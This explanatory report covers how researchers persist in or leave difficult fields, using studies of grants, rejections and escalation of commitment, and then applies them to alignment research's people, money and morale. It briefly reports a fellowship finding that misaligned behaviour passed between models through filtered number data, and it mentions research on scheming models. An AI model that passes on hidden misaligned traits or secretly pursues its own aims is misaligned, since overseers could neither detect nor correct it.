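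Azoulay and colleagues divided each star's recent work into narrow subfields, using software that groups papers by content, regardless of who wrote or cited them. An average subfield contained about 76 papers by the time of the death. They matched each of the 3,076 subfields with several controls, built from papers by living stars of similar age. These papers had appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. They then compared how much activity changed in the two groups after the death. The two groups had followed the same trend before the death, which supports the view that the death caused the later difference. About 40 percent of the deaths were sudden, and the main results also held for those alone.

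Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, too small an increase to distinguish reliably from no change. NIH grants followed the same pattern. The extra papers were also unusually influential. The number in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not grow.

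The new papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, rather than from established rivals. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas and on papers from outside the subfield. Their work rarely overturned the subfield's accepted views.

Azoulay and colleagues rejected the explanation that the stars had used their power to block rivals, because in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal. They think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. More outsiders entered after a highly cited star died than after a less cited one did. When the star was highly cited, the size of the increase also depended on who remained in the field.

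| Subfields that had lost a highly cited star | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
| --- | --- |
| Papers less similar in content | +22% |
| Papers more similar in content | +7% |
| Fewer of the star's collaborators on NIH panels | +14% |
| More of the star's collaborators on NIH panels | −8% |
| Collaborators with a smaller share of NIH funding | +19% |
| Collaborators with a larger share of NIH funding | +9% |

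These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways, and several of the differences could be due to chance. The 8 percent fall is well within the margin of error. But the comparisons give some support to Zaven Khachaturian's recollection that amyloid's partisans came to fill the review panels. A famous scientist may be able to influence a panel through allies without sitting on it.

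Azoulay and colleagues don't conclude that fields would do better if their leaders left sooner. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Control by a few leaders might also help a young subfield build on shared methods, and the prospect of becoming such a leader might encourage people to take risks early. The subfields were also tiny. An approach as large as amyloid contains many such subfields and many stars, so any one person's death would probably change it much less.

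### Leaving after a rejection

Researchers working on long shots can expect many rejections, and a field's survival depends partly on how many of them give up. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied for an R01, the NIH's standard grant for projects that scientists propose, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Using applications from 1990 to 2005, they compared people who scored just below the funding cut-off with people who scored just above it. The two groups were alike beforehand on every characteristic the researchers measured, so differences in their later careers should be due mostly to which side of the cut-off they fell on.

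A narrow rejection raised an applicant's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Those who left had all finished a long training and built a record good enough to come within a few points of a grant.

In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by those who remained were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. They published about as many papers each as the winners, although they received $0.27 million less from the NIH over that period. In a stricter analysis, which used only the effect of crossing the cut-off, a near miss raised citations per paper by 34 percent, but this estimate only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

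One explanation is selection. If rejection mostly drove out weaker scientists, the average of those left would rise even if nobody improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing enough winners to make the losses in the two groups equal. They removed those who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which raised the remaining winners' average more than real departures would be likely to. The rejected scientists still had a higher hit rate. By a rough calculation, removing 12.6 percent of the winners, all with an average number of papers and no hits, would raise the winners' hit rate from 13.3 to 15.2 percent, still below the rejected group's 16.1 percent.

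Something else must have helped the survivors, but Wang and colleagues could not find it. They checked whether the rejected scientists had switched subjects, moved to other institutions, found better collaborators or tried more novel work. They found only a slight move towards fashionable topics, and accounting for it did not close the gap. They suggest the rest may come from greater effort or determination, which grant records do not measure.

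The extra departures roughly cancel the higher hit rate, so 100 narrowly rejected scientists would produce about as many hit papers in total as 100 narrow winners. The result therefore doesn't support rejecting more people. It also covers only people who came close, and a scientist whose proposal a panel called fringe may respond differently. The study measured whether people stayed in the NIH system, not whether they stayed in their field, so someone who gave up on an HIV vaccine and won a grant to study influenza would count as having stayed.

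A funding delay can harm a laboratory even when its grant is eventually renewed. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH renewals arrived late. Over the two years around the delay, they spent over 20 percent less in an average month, and over 90 percent less at the lowest point. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff, though laboratories with other grants could limit it. A field that depends on one agency has less of that protection, as the HIV trial networks found in 2026 when the NIH delayed their next funding cycle.

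### Grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought it was almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. If it had failed, he would have lost his funding. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

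In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) begin with this story and ask whether a different kind of grant would lead more scientists to take such risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. The first review is lenient. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointment at that stage, and their achievements had little effect on the decision. At the second review, 28 percent of those remaining lost theirs, and achievements mattered a good deal. Anyone who loses an appointment gets two more years of funding while they look for another source.

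Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared how output changed for 69 Hughes investigators and 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes group before the appointment. The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent and almost doubled the number in the most-cited 1 percent. It also led the investigators to publish 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The groups looked much the same for the first three years, and the Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme after three years, about the length of a short NIH grant, would have seen no benefit.

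The extra failures make it harder to argue that the institute just picked people who were about to succeed, because better scientists should fail less often. But the institute didn't choose investigators at random, and its judges may be good at spotting people who are ready to try something new. The Hughes investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees, so *Incentives and Creativity* cannot fully separate the effect of patience from that of money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso add that it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, anyone could expand the programme, because only exceptionally promising scientists are eligible.

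In 2008 AVAC proposed seven-year awards to keep young scientists in HIV vaccine research. The Hughes results support the idea that long grants encourage risky work, but they don't show that people stay on the same problem. After their appointment, the Hughes investigators changed the subjects of their papers more than the prize winners did. A scientist with ten secure years is as free to leave a long shot for something more promising as to persist with it. A funder who wants scientists to work patiently on one problem would have to restrict the money to that problem while leaving the choice of approach open. Neither the Hughes institute nor an ordinary NIH grant does both.

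### Newcomers and incumbents

Money can bring people into a field, but these studies suggest that many of them will find it hard to stay. A newcomer's work is likely to attract fewer citations at first, and the targeted grant runs out after about four years. She must then compete for ordinary grants with people who have spent their careers on the subject, before a panel that looks at her publications. A junior scientist who narrowly misses a grant becomes more likely to leave the NIH system for good. A recruitment drive may therefore need to set aside money for second grants as well as first ones. Researchers could test this by tracking the Alzheimer's newcomers of 2015 to 2018 alongside similar scientists who never changed fields.

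The outsiders who entered after a star's death seem to contradict the pivot penalty, because they wrote unusually influential papers in a subfield that was new to them. This may be partly because a subfield of 76 papers is so narrow that a scientist can enter it without going far from earlier work. The outsiders also chose when to enter and brought something the subfield lacked, whereas a scientist whose subject has collapsed has to move whether or not she has anything new to contribute.

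Established scientists keep a subfield going, but they also keep others out. The 20.7 percent fall in collaborators' papers measures how much work had depended on one person. In the average subfield, newcomers more than replaced the lost work, but only because plenty of capable people nearby had been waiting for an opening. If a field is so unpromising that few outsiders want to enter, it may lose that work when a leader dies or leaves, without newcomers to make up for it. This is a guess, because none of these studies separates fields by their perceived odds of success.

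Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from American life sciences, which have a single dominant funder and many small laboratories, and much of it is old. In an interview with Statecraft, a former head of the NIH's external funding said that the agency once funded 60 percent of applications and now funds about 10 percent. At the current rate, a narrow rejection may be weaker evidence of a scientist's ability than it was in the 1990s, but it may also be harder to recover from. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect insiders to take over more often after a leader dies in fields that need expensive specialised equipment, as fusion does, because insiders are likely to control access to the machines. They also leave open whether their results apply to companies, where much of the research on fusion and alignment now takes place.

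## Experiments and surveys on morale and giving up

Grant records show that some scientists leave after a setback and others stay and do better work, but they don't show why. Psychologists and economists have tried to isolate the reasons with experiments, mostly on students doing tasks that take an hour or less. Surveys of alignment researchers reach people whose work is unlikely to succeed, but only a few dozen at a time.

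### Putting more into a failing choice

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million for research and development, while the other half read that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people commit more to a failing choice because they want to show they were right to make it.

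The students may have been more sensible than that suggests. Someone who picks a division presumably has reasons for choosing it, and a bad result doesn't cancel all of them. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that responsibility mattered little once they accounted for which option people had preferred at the start. Similarly, a scientist who chose to work on amyloid because of the genetic evidence still has that evidence after a failed trial.

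Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result. The failed replication, from 2021, had 365 Polish-speaking participants, who gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's students had written a short justification of their first choice. This may matter because writing a justification could help commit people to a choice, and scientists write one in every grant proposal. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis was fixed in advance, found partial support for Staw.

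In 2012, Dustin Sleesman, Donald Conlon and colleagues combined the results of several decades of escalation experiments. People generally escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, when they had already spent a lot, and when failure threatened their self-image. They escalated less when they had information about what else the money could buy. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one.

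In a 1992 experiment, Staw and Itamar Simonson also tested ways to reduce escalation. Three worked reasonably well: setting a minimum target beforehand and agreeing to change course if the project missed it, judging decision-makers by how they decided instead of how the decision turned out, and making a bad outcome less threatening to them. The reviews fusion's planners scheduled in 1976 were an example of the first. Another common suggestion is to hand the decision to somebody new, and the mixed result that FORRT lists comes from a test of that idea.

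Sticking with a failing choice can also benefit the person who does it. In three experiments with 3,888 people, observers entrusted 29 percent more money to decision-makers who had done so than to those who had not. Their trust was justified, since the people who had persisted later returned 15 percent more. A laboratory head who abandons an approach may therefore lose some trust among students and partners who had relied on that approach, even if the decision is correct.

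The students Staw tested were spending imaginary money and had no career at stake. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with managers who develop new products, a sample closer to research staff. They found that two kinds of earlier mistake, persisting with a failing project and dropping a promising one too soon, affected later escalation differently. Experiments in Staw's tradition usually treat only the first as a mistake, but a field with few workable approaches can lose as much from the second.

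### Paying people to explore

Economists have tested whether people try more new things when early failure doesn't reduce their pay. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had participants at a Harvard laboratory run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district, and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The best plan was to sell sweet pink lemonade cheaply outside a school. Moving there raised profits only if players also changed at least two other things, so those who explored usually lost money at first.

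The players received different pay schemes at random. Profits were in "francs", worth one US cent each.

| Pay scheme | Players | Ended at the best location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed wage of 50 francs a round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends early if the first ten rounds earn under 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
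| The same, with 250 francs' compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Players paid from the first round mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage could explore without risk but had less reason to do it carefully. Fifty-five percent of them kept proper records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of basing pay on the last ten rounds, because players could reach 800 francs safely by following the old manager's advice. Compensation restored about half of that benefit.

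These results fit the record of the Howard Hughes investigators, whose first review was lenient and who produced both more hits and more failures than comparable scientists. The lemonade experiment has the advantage of random assignment, but its players worked for only about an hour and earned an average of $24. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of it with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The repeat was still under way in March 2026.

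A more serious difference is that the game always had a better location, and a careful player could find it within ten rounds. A researcher on a nearly hopeless problem may explore just as carefully for thirty years and find nothing, because there is nothing to find or the tools don't exist yet. The experiment supports protecting people from early failure, but a funder can't use it to decide how long that early period should last.

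### Small steps forward

To study motivation over months, Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer asked 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies to fill in a short diary at the end of each working day, and collected nearly 12,000 entries. In *The Progress Principle* (2011) they reported that progress in work that mattered to the person distinguished good days from bad more than anything else did. People had moved forward on 76 percent of their best days and suffered a setback on 13 percent. On their worst days the figures were 25 and 67 percent. Even small steps often had a large effect on mood.

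Many of these people were developing new products, some in chemical and technology companies, so they resembled research scientists more than Staw's students did. But their projects typically ended within months, and they could usually expect to finish. The diaries also can't fully separate cause from effect, since a person in a good mood may notice more progress.

If the finding holds for scientists, it helps explain how interim measures keep people working for decades. It also suggests a danger that a team could have excellent morale while pursuing the wrong approach. Progress can feel good whether or not it leads to the goal, as with the T-cell responses to Merck's HIV vaccine.

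Researchers can get around this by designing work so that a failure also counts as progress, as the designers of staged HIV vaccines have done. Failing probably feels worse when they learn little from it.

### Dropping a goal and taking up another

Psychologists who study goals have asked whether people are better off giving up when a goal is out of reach. In 2003 Carsten Wrosch and colleagues introduced a questionnaire that separately measures how easily a person stops putting effort into an unattainable goal (disengagement) and how readily they find and pursue a new one (reengagement). They gave it to undergraduates, adults of different ages, and parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who readily took up new goals tended to report greater wellbeing, and this link was strongest among those who found it hard to let go of old ones.

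A 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples by Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath found that quality of life correlated weakly with how easily people let go of goals (0.08) and how easily they took up new ones (0.19). If two people differ in how easily they let go, the one who finds it easier will have the better quality of life about 53 times in 100. For taking up new goals, the figure is about 56. Letting go was linked mainly to less distress rather than more happiness. But in samples already at risk of depression, people who let go easily tended to have more depressive symptoms. A larger 2025 review by Hugh Riddell and colleagues also linked letting go to less distress, and taking up new goals to better functioning more broadly.

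Few of these people were scientists, and nearly all of the evidence is correlational. People who are already doing well may find it easier to move on. Still, the results suggest that advice to quit should include something to move to. For a researcher, that could be another approach in the same field, which keeps her knowledge useful, or a different field, where the pivot penalty is likely to be larger.

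A researcher's wellbeing can also conflict with the field's interest. Some of the narrowly rejected applicants who left the NIH system may have been happier for it, though grant records don't measure this. But if one of them was among the last few people working on a neglected approach, the field may have lost a lot.

### What alignment researchers expect

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a conference on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25 percent. The mean was 34 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. The published results cover only invitees who agreed to share their answers, and exclude most junior researchers and people who had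 already left the field.

These figures are not the odds that alignment research will succeed. Humanity could avoid disaster because governments stop dangerous systems from being developed or because alignment turns out to be easier than expected, and it could suffer a disaster unrelated to AI. But a median of 25 percent is far from MIRI's view that catastrophe is extremely likely, and most of these leaders seem to regard the situation as dangerous rather than nearly hopeless.

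An earlier survey asked about research more directly. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the organiser wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues in 2021, and 44 replied (38 percent). *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance that the future would lose much of its value because people did too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for the chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. No respondent gave DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories, as their affiliation. Most of the people asked did not answer, so the median for the whole group could have been almost anything.

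AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported in 2024 that alignment researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level. When given the statement that it was, they most often chose "somewhat disagree". They also thought that existing agendas left out much of the range of plausible approaches, and critics made the same complaint about amyloid research. The survey predates the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

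### Burnout and the wish to leave

The best recent figures on morale come from a survey of about 80 people. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, discussed it in a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68 percent), followed by feeling like an impostor (60 percent), burnout (59 percent), guilt (56 percent) and anxiety (54 percent). Hopelessness or depression affected 29 percent. About half thought such problems had made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving.

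The respondents chose to take part, and people under strain may have been more eager to. Some worked on animal welfare or other causes instead of AI. Even with a random sample of 80, the 45 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The survey also couldn't reach people who had burned out and left. The figure isn't unusual for research. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 percent had considered leaving science because of mental-health concerns related to their work.

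Hopelessness is near the bottom of the list, so low odds are probably not the main source of strain. This fits an explanation in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay by someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations. The essay reports a senior programme manager's suggestion that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours. Anyone who believes the work might prevent a catastrophe can always find a reason to continue and finds it hard to justify a break.

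The essay also describes a resident on a summer programme there who was well connected in AI safety and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. The resident burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain this. The resident already found it hard to separate work from personal life, in a place where people discuss AI safety over lunch and go home to housemates who work on AI. Ordinary job insecurity probably contributes too, since many newcomers, like postdoctoral researchers, move between short fellowships with no permanent job in sight. Shorter hours alone might not help much, and a more hopeful forecast might not either.

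### The argument over "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it "die with slightly more dignity". A person gained dignity by doing something that really raised the chance of survival, however slightly, so he was not telling people to give up. He recommended the change of goal especially for its emotional effect. When an imagined reader in the post asked whether it was an April Fool's joke, he left the answer to the reader. MIRI did later change its strategy, but to campaigning on policy.

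Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds earns one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent earns one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 percent, although the second increase is about 170 times as large. For someone with a single estimate of the odds, the project that earns the most bits also adds the most to the chance of survival, so the scale changes only how large an achievement feels.

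The scale can mislead someone who is unsure how bad things are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she lives in a bad world, where the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that she lives in a good one, where it is 50 percent. Project X would double the odds of survival in the bad world and do nothing in the good one. Project Y would do nothing in the bad world but raise the odds by a fifth in the good one, which would increase the chance of survival there from 50 to about 54.5 percent. If she averages the gains in bits across the two worlds, X looks over thirty times better. But X adds only 0.09 percentage points to her overall chance of survival, while Y adds 0.45. She should work on Y, even though she probably lives in the bad world.

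Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, made a related point within days in a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a good player plans around drawing it. Ladish agreed with much of Yudkowsky's post but thought its framing would reduce people's motivation. Other readers worried that it would drive newcomers away or make anxious people feel worse.

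Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this answer. He warned that people who can't bear the odds tend to base their plans on convenient assumptions, such as that a rival laboratory will cooperate. One such assumption may be reasonable, but people rarely stop at one. If a plan needs four independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is less than 1 percent. Playing to an out avoids this problem only if the player keeps track of how unlikely the card is. Yudkowsky also feared that desperate people would justify harmful acts to themselves.

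Yudkowsky's proposal resembles what Wrosch and colleagues would call disengaging from one goal and reengaging with another, and people who do that readily are slightly better off on average. The diary study supports the proposal less, because it found that people feel better when they can see their progress, and nobody can see the chance of survival rise from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. An alignment researcher would still need interim measures, such as a test that catches a model deceiving its users, and those measures could improve without any progress on the real problem.

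The escalation experiments partly support the warning about false hope, since some people put more into their own failing choices. But the students in Staw's experiment were defending a decision rather than a hopeful view of the future, and the effect has not replicated reliably. The practical remedy, for optimists and pessimists alike, is for a group to decide in advance what result would make it change its agenda.

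None of these experiments tested the main complaint, that hearing low odds makes people work less or leave, because none varied the odds people heard. Training programmes for new alignment researchers could test it by randomly assigning participants to discuss the estimates of either a pessimistic or a more hopeful expert, then checking a year later who was still in the field. Both sets of estimates would be available to everyone after the discussions. The test would need nearly 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a fall in retention from 80 to 70 percent, so several programmes would have to run it together.

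## The people, money and deadline of alignment research

According to the most detailed count, from September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The person who made that count had estimated 300 and 100 three years earlier. AI safety is broader than alignment because it also includes work on misuse and computer security.

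The compiler searched for relevant organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn entries and publications. Readers soon found errors in both directions. One Berkeley centre was listed at 10 FTEs, but a member put the number at about 18. A researcher at a Cambridge institute listed at 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

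The growth rate is less certain than the total. The compiler assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early counts, so the published growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff is probably too low, unless the longer list of organisations accounts for much of the rise.

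The largest gap in the 2025 count is probably at the AI companies. It listed 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, put the number of safety staff at those three companies and xAI at roughly 373, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI. Olson didn't define "safety", and some of these people may moderate content or write policy. If all of them did technical safety research, the 2025 total would rise from about 600 to about 900.

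One company can now change these numbers in a few weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count.

### How people enter

Most newcomers to technical research now arrive through fellowships, short paid programmes that pair them with an experienced researcher. The best known is MATS. Its ten-week autumn 2026 programme offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing come to about $30,000 a fellow, far less than the $1 million a year Myers estimated for moving an established life scientist to a new topic. Recruiting for alignment costs less because many newcomers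 don't yet have a laboratory to move, and because they can run useful experiments on rented computers.

Fellows also produce research. Anthropic describes a project from its own programme in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

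About 2,200 people applied to the MATS fellowship for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. But across all the technical fellowships, between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish in 2026, more than the entire field had in 2025.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that around 80 percent of 647 alumni of nine fellowships were working in AI safety. MATS reports a similar share for its own alumni. Clay advises treating the figure as a rough indication, since he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and relied on his own judgment in many cases. He also found only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to list it. If the 647 were half of all alumni, and only half of the others stayed in the field, the true share would be 65 percent.

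Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, it would be weak evidence of what the programmes achieve, because they choose people who already want to work in the field and are good enough to be hired. The fairest test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as Wang and colleagues did with NIH grants. MATS could do this because it has 2,200 applicants and a ranked list.

The field also seems unlikely to have work for 80 percent of the 2026 fellows, who would add at least 1,600 people to about 1,100. The mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Clay found that about a fifth of fellows did more than one fellowship and so were counted more than once, and the 2025 count missed many jobs. But employers say they are short of senior researchers who can supervise others, so a surplus of juniors is likely. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025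 survey of 123 alumni, suggests what the successful ones gained. Thirty-two credited MATS with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the analysis, but the replies fit the finding that a recommendation from inside a discipline removes much of an outsider's disadvantage.

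Universities are a slower route into alignment research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Students now want to study it, but a university can't afford to train a leading model, and a computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

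### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of alignment research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups "navigating transformative AI", according to the publication Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving. If that total covers two years or so, it averages about $100 million a year. The NIH spent nearly six times that yearly amount on HIV vaccines in 2022.

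Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and it will not fund some kinds of project. Alignment's charities and independent researchers therefore depend on one funder almost as heavily as HIV vaccine research depended on the NIH. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as grantmakers in AI safety in early 2026.

Governments contribute mainly through their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 50 full-time-equivalent technical staff in the 2025 count, more than any other organisation on the list. American science agencies have shown little interest in alignment research.

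The companies may well spend more than everyone else. If each of Olson's 373 people costs $1 million a year, including salary and computing, the companies would spend more than three times as much as Coefficient Giving. The $1 million is a guess, but the conclusion would still hold at half that amount.

These funding sources may also become less independent of each other. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement. Many people in the field had expected its stock market listing to turn its shareholders into new donors. If it does, a fall in the price of AI shares could cut company budgets and charitable gifts at the same time. Fusion funding was better protected because its sponsors had different motives.

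### Working for the companies that build the systems

Drug companies pay for most trials of their own drugs, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. Alignment researchers at AI companies mostly have no comparable outside judge, and their employer also decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Another complaint was that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

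If companies hold back unwelcome results, the published record will make alignment look easier than it is. Suppose a company tests a method 100 times and it works 50 times. If the company publishes 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures, outsiders see a success rate of 75 percent. Academic journals have a similar bias towards positive results, but unlike the companies, they do not sell the product being tested.

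Some employees have decided to leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within a week in February. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, and his announcement drew wide attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

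The usual defence is that the companies have the most capable models and the power to change how they are built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

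He concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the harm from this speedup may outweigh the method's benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so raising rivals to them does little to make up for racing. He also suspects that some recruits mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

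Staff seem to have some influence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported in October that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies. The transfer of more than 100 people at Anthropic followed within two months, although nobody outside can tell how much staff pressure contributed to it. An outsider judging these arguments would learn more from independent inspection than from resignations or promises. Amodei has proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun to do so.

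### A close community

Alignment researchers are unusually close to one another. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and Transformer describes circles in which researchers, funders and company staff share offices, houses and relationships. Many publish first on LessWrong, and to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members. Critics say this closeness lets a few ideas spread without enough scrutiny. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rediscover existing methods. A paper on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, warned that a tight-knit group of worried authors may read too much into odd behaviour. It compared them to the researchers who overestimated apes' use of language fifty years ago.

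Researchers reply that they can't wait for journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when models change so quickly. Peer review in computer science is also poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. The field became close-knit partly because almost nobody else would work on the problem during the field's first decade.

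Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not to avoid outside criticism afterwards. Shared assumptions are the greater danger, because they can make several approaches fail together. The 2025 count used 17 labels for technical work, but about a fifth of the people were at organisations labelled as interpretability, and only eight were at active organisations working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems that MIRI once specialised in. The labels are crude, since each organisation got only one. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, calls each fellowship project a bet. Established researchers choose most of the projects that newcomers work on, so fellowships may reinforce the pattern.

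A different complaint, from inside MIRI, is that the field's most original researchers don't "stack". Each follows an intuition that few others share, so a newcomer with vision starts a new line of work instead of speeding up an old one. If every line took exactly 30 years to succeed, adding more lines would save no time.

The example depends on every line taking equally long. Suppose instead that each line independently takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. A single line would take 30 years on average. With ten lines, the first success would come after about 14 years on average, and with a hundred, after a little over 10. So new lines save a lot of time at first, but they can't bring the wait below 10 years, the shortest time a line can take. The complaint also fits theory better than experiments. When one team publishes a test or a tool for looking inside models,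 another can use it the next day.

Critics accuse alignment researchers both of crowding into the same subject and of spreading across too many. Both criticisms can be true, because the crowding is mostly in experimental work and the spreading is mostly in theory. A funder might respond by paying for more independent lines of theory and asking experimenters to work with outsiders.

### The deadline

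Fusion missed its target dates and Alzheimer's research missed its goal for 2025, but both fields carried on. Alignment researchers may have a deadline they can't extend, because other people set it. If a company builds an AI system that people can't control before researchers know how to align it, later progress may be useless.

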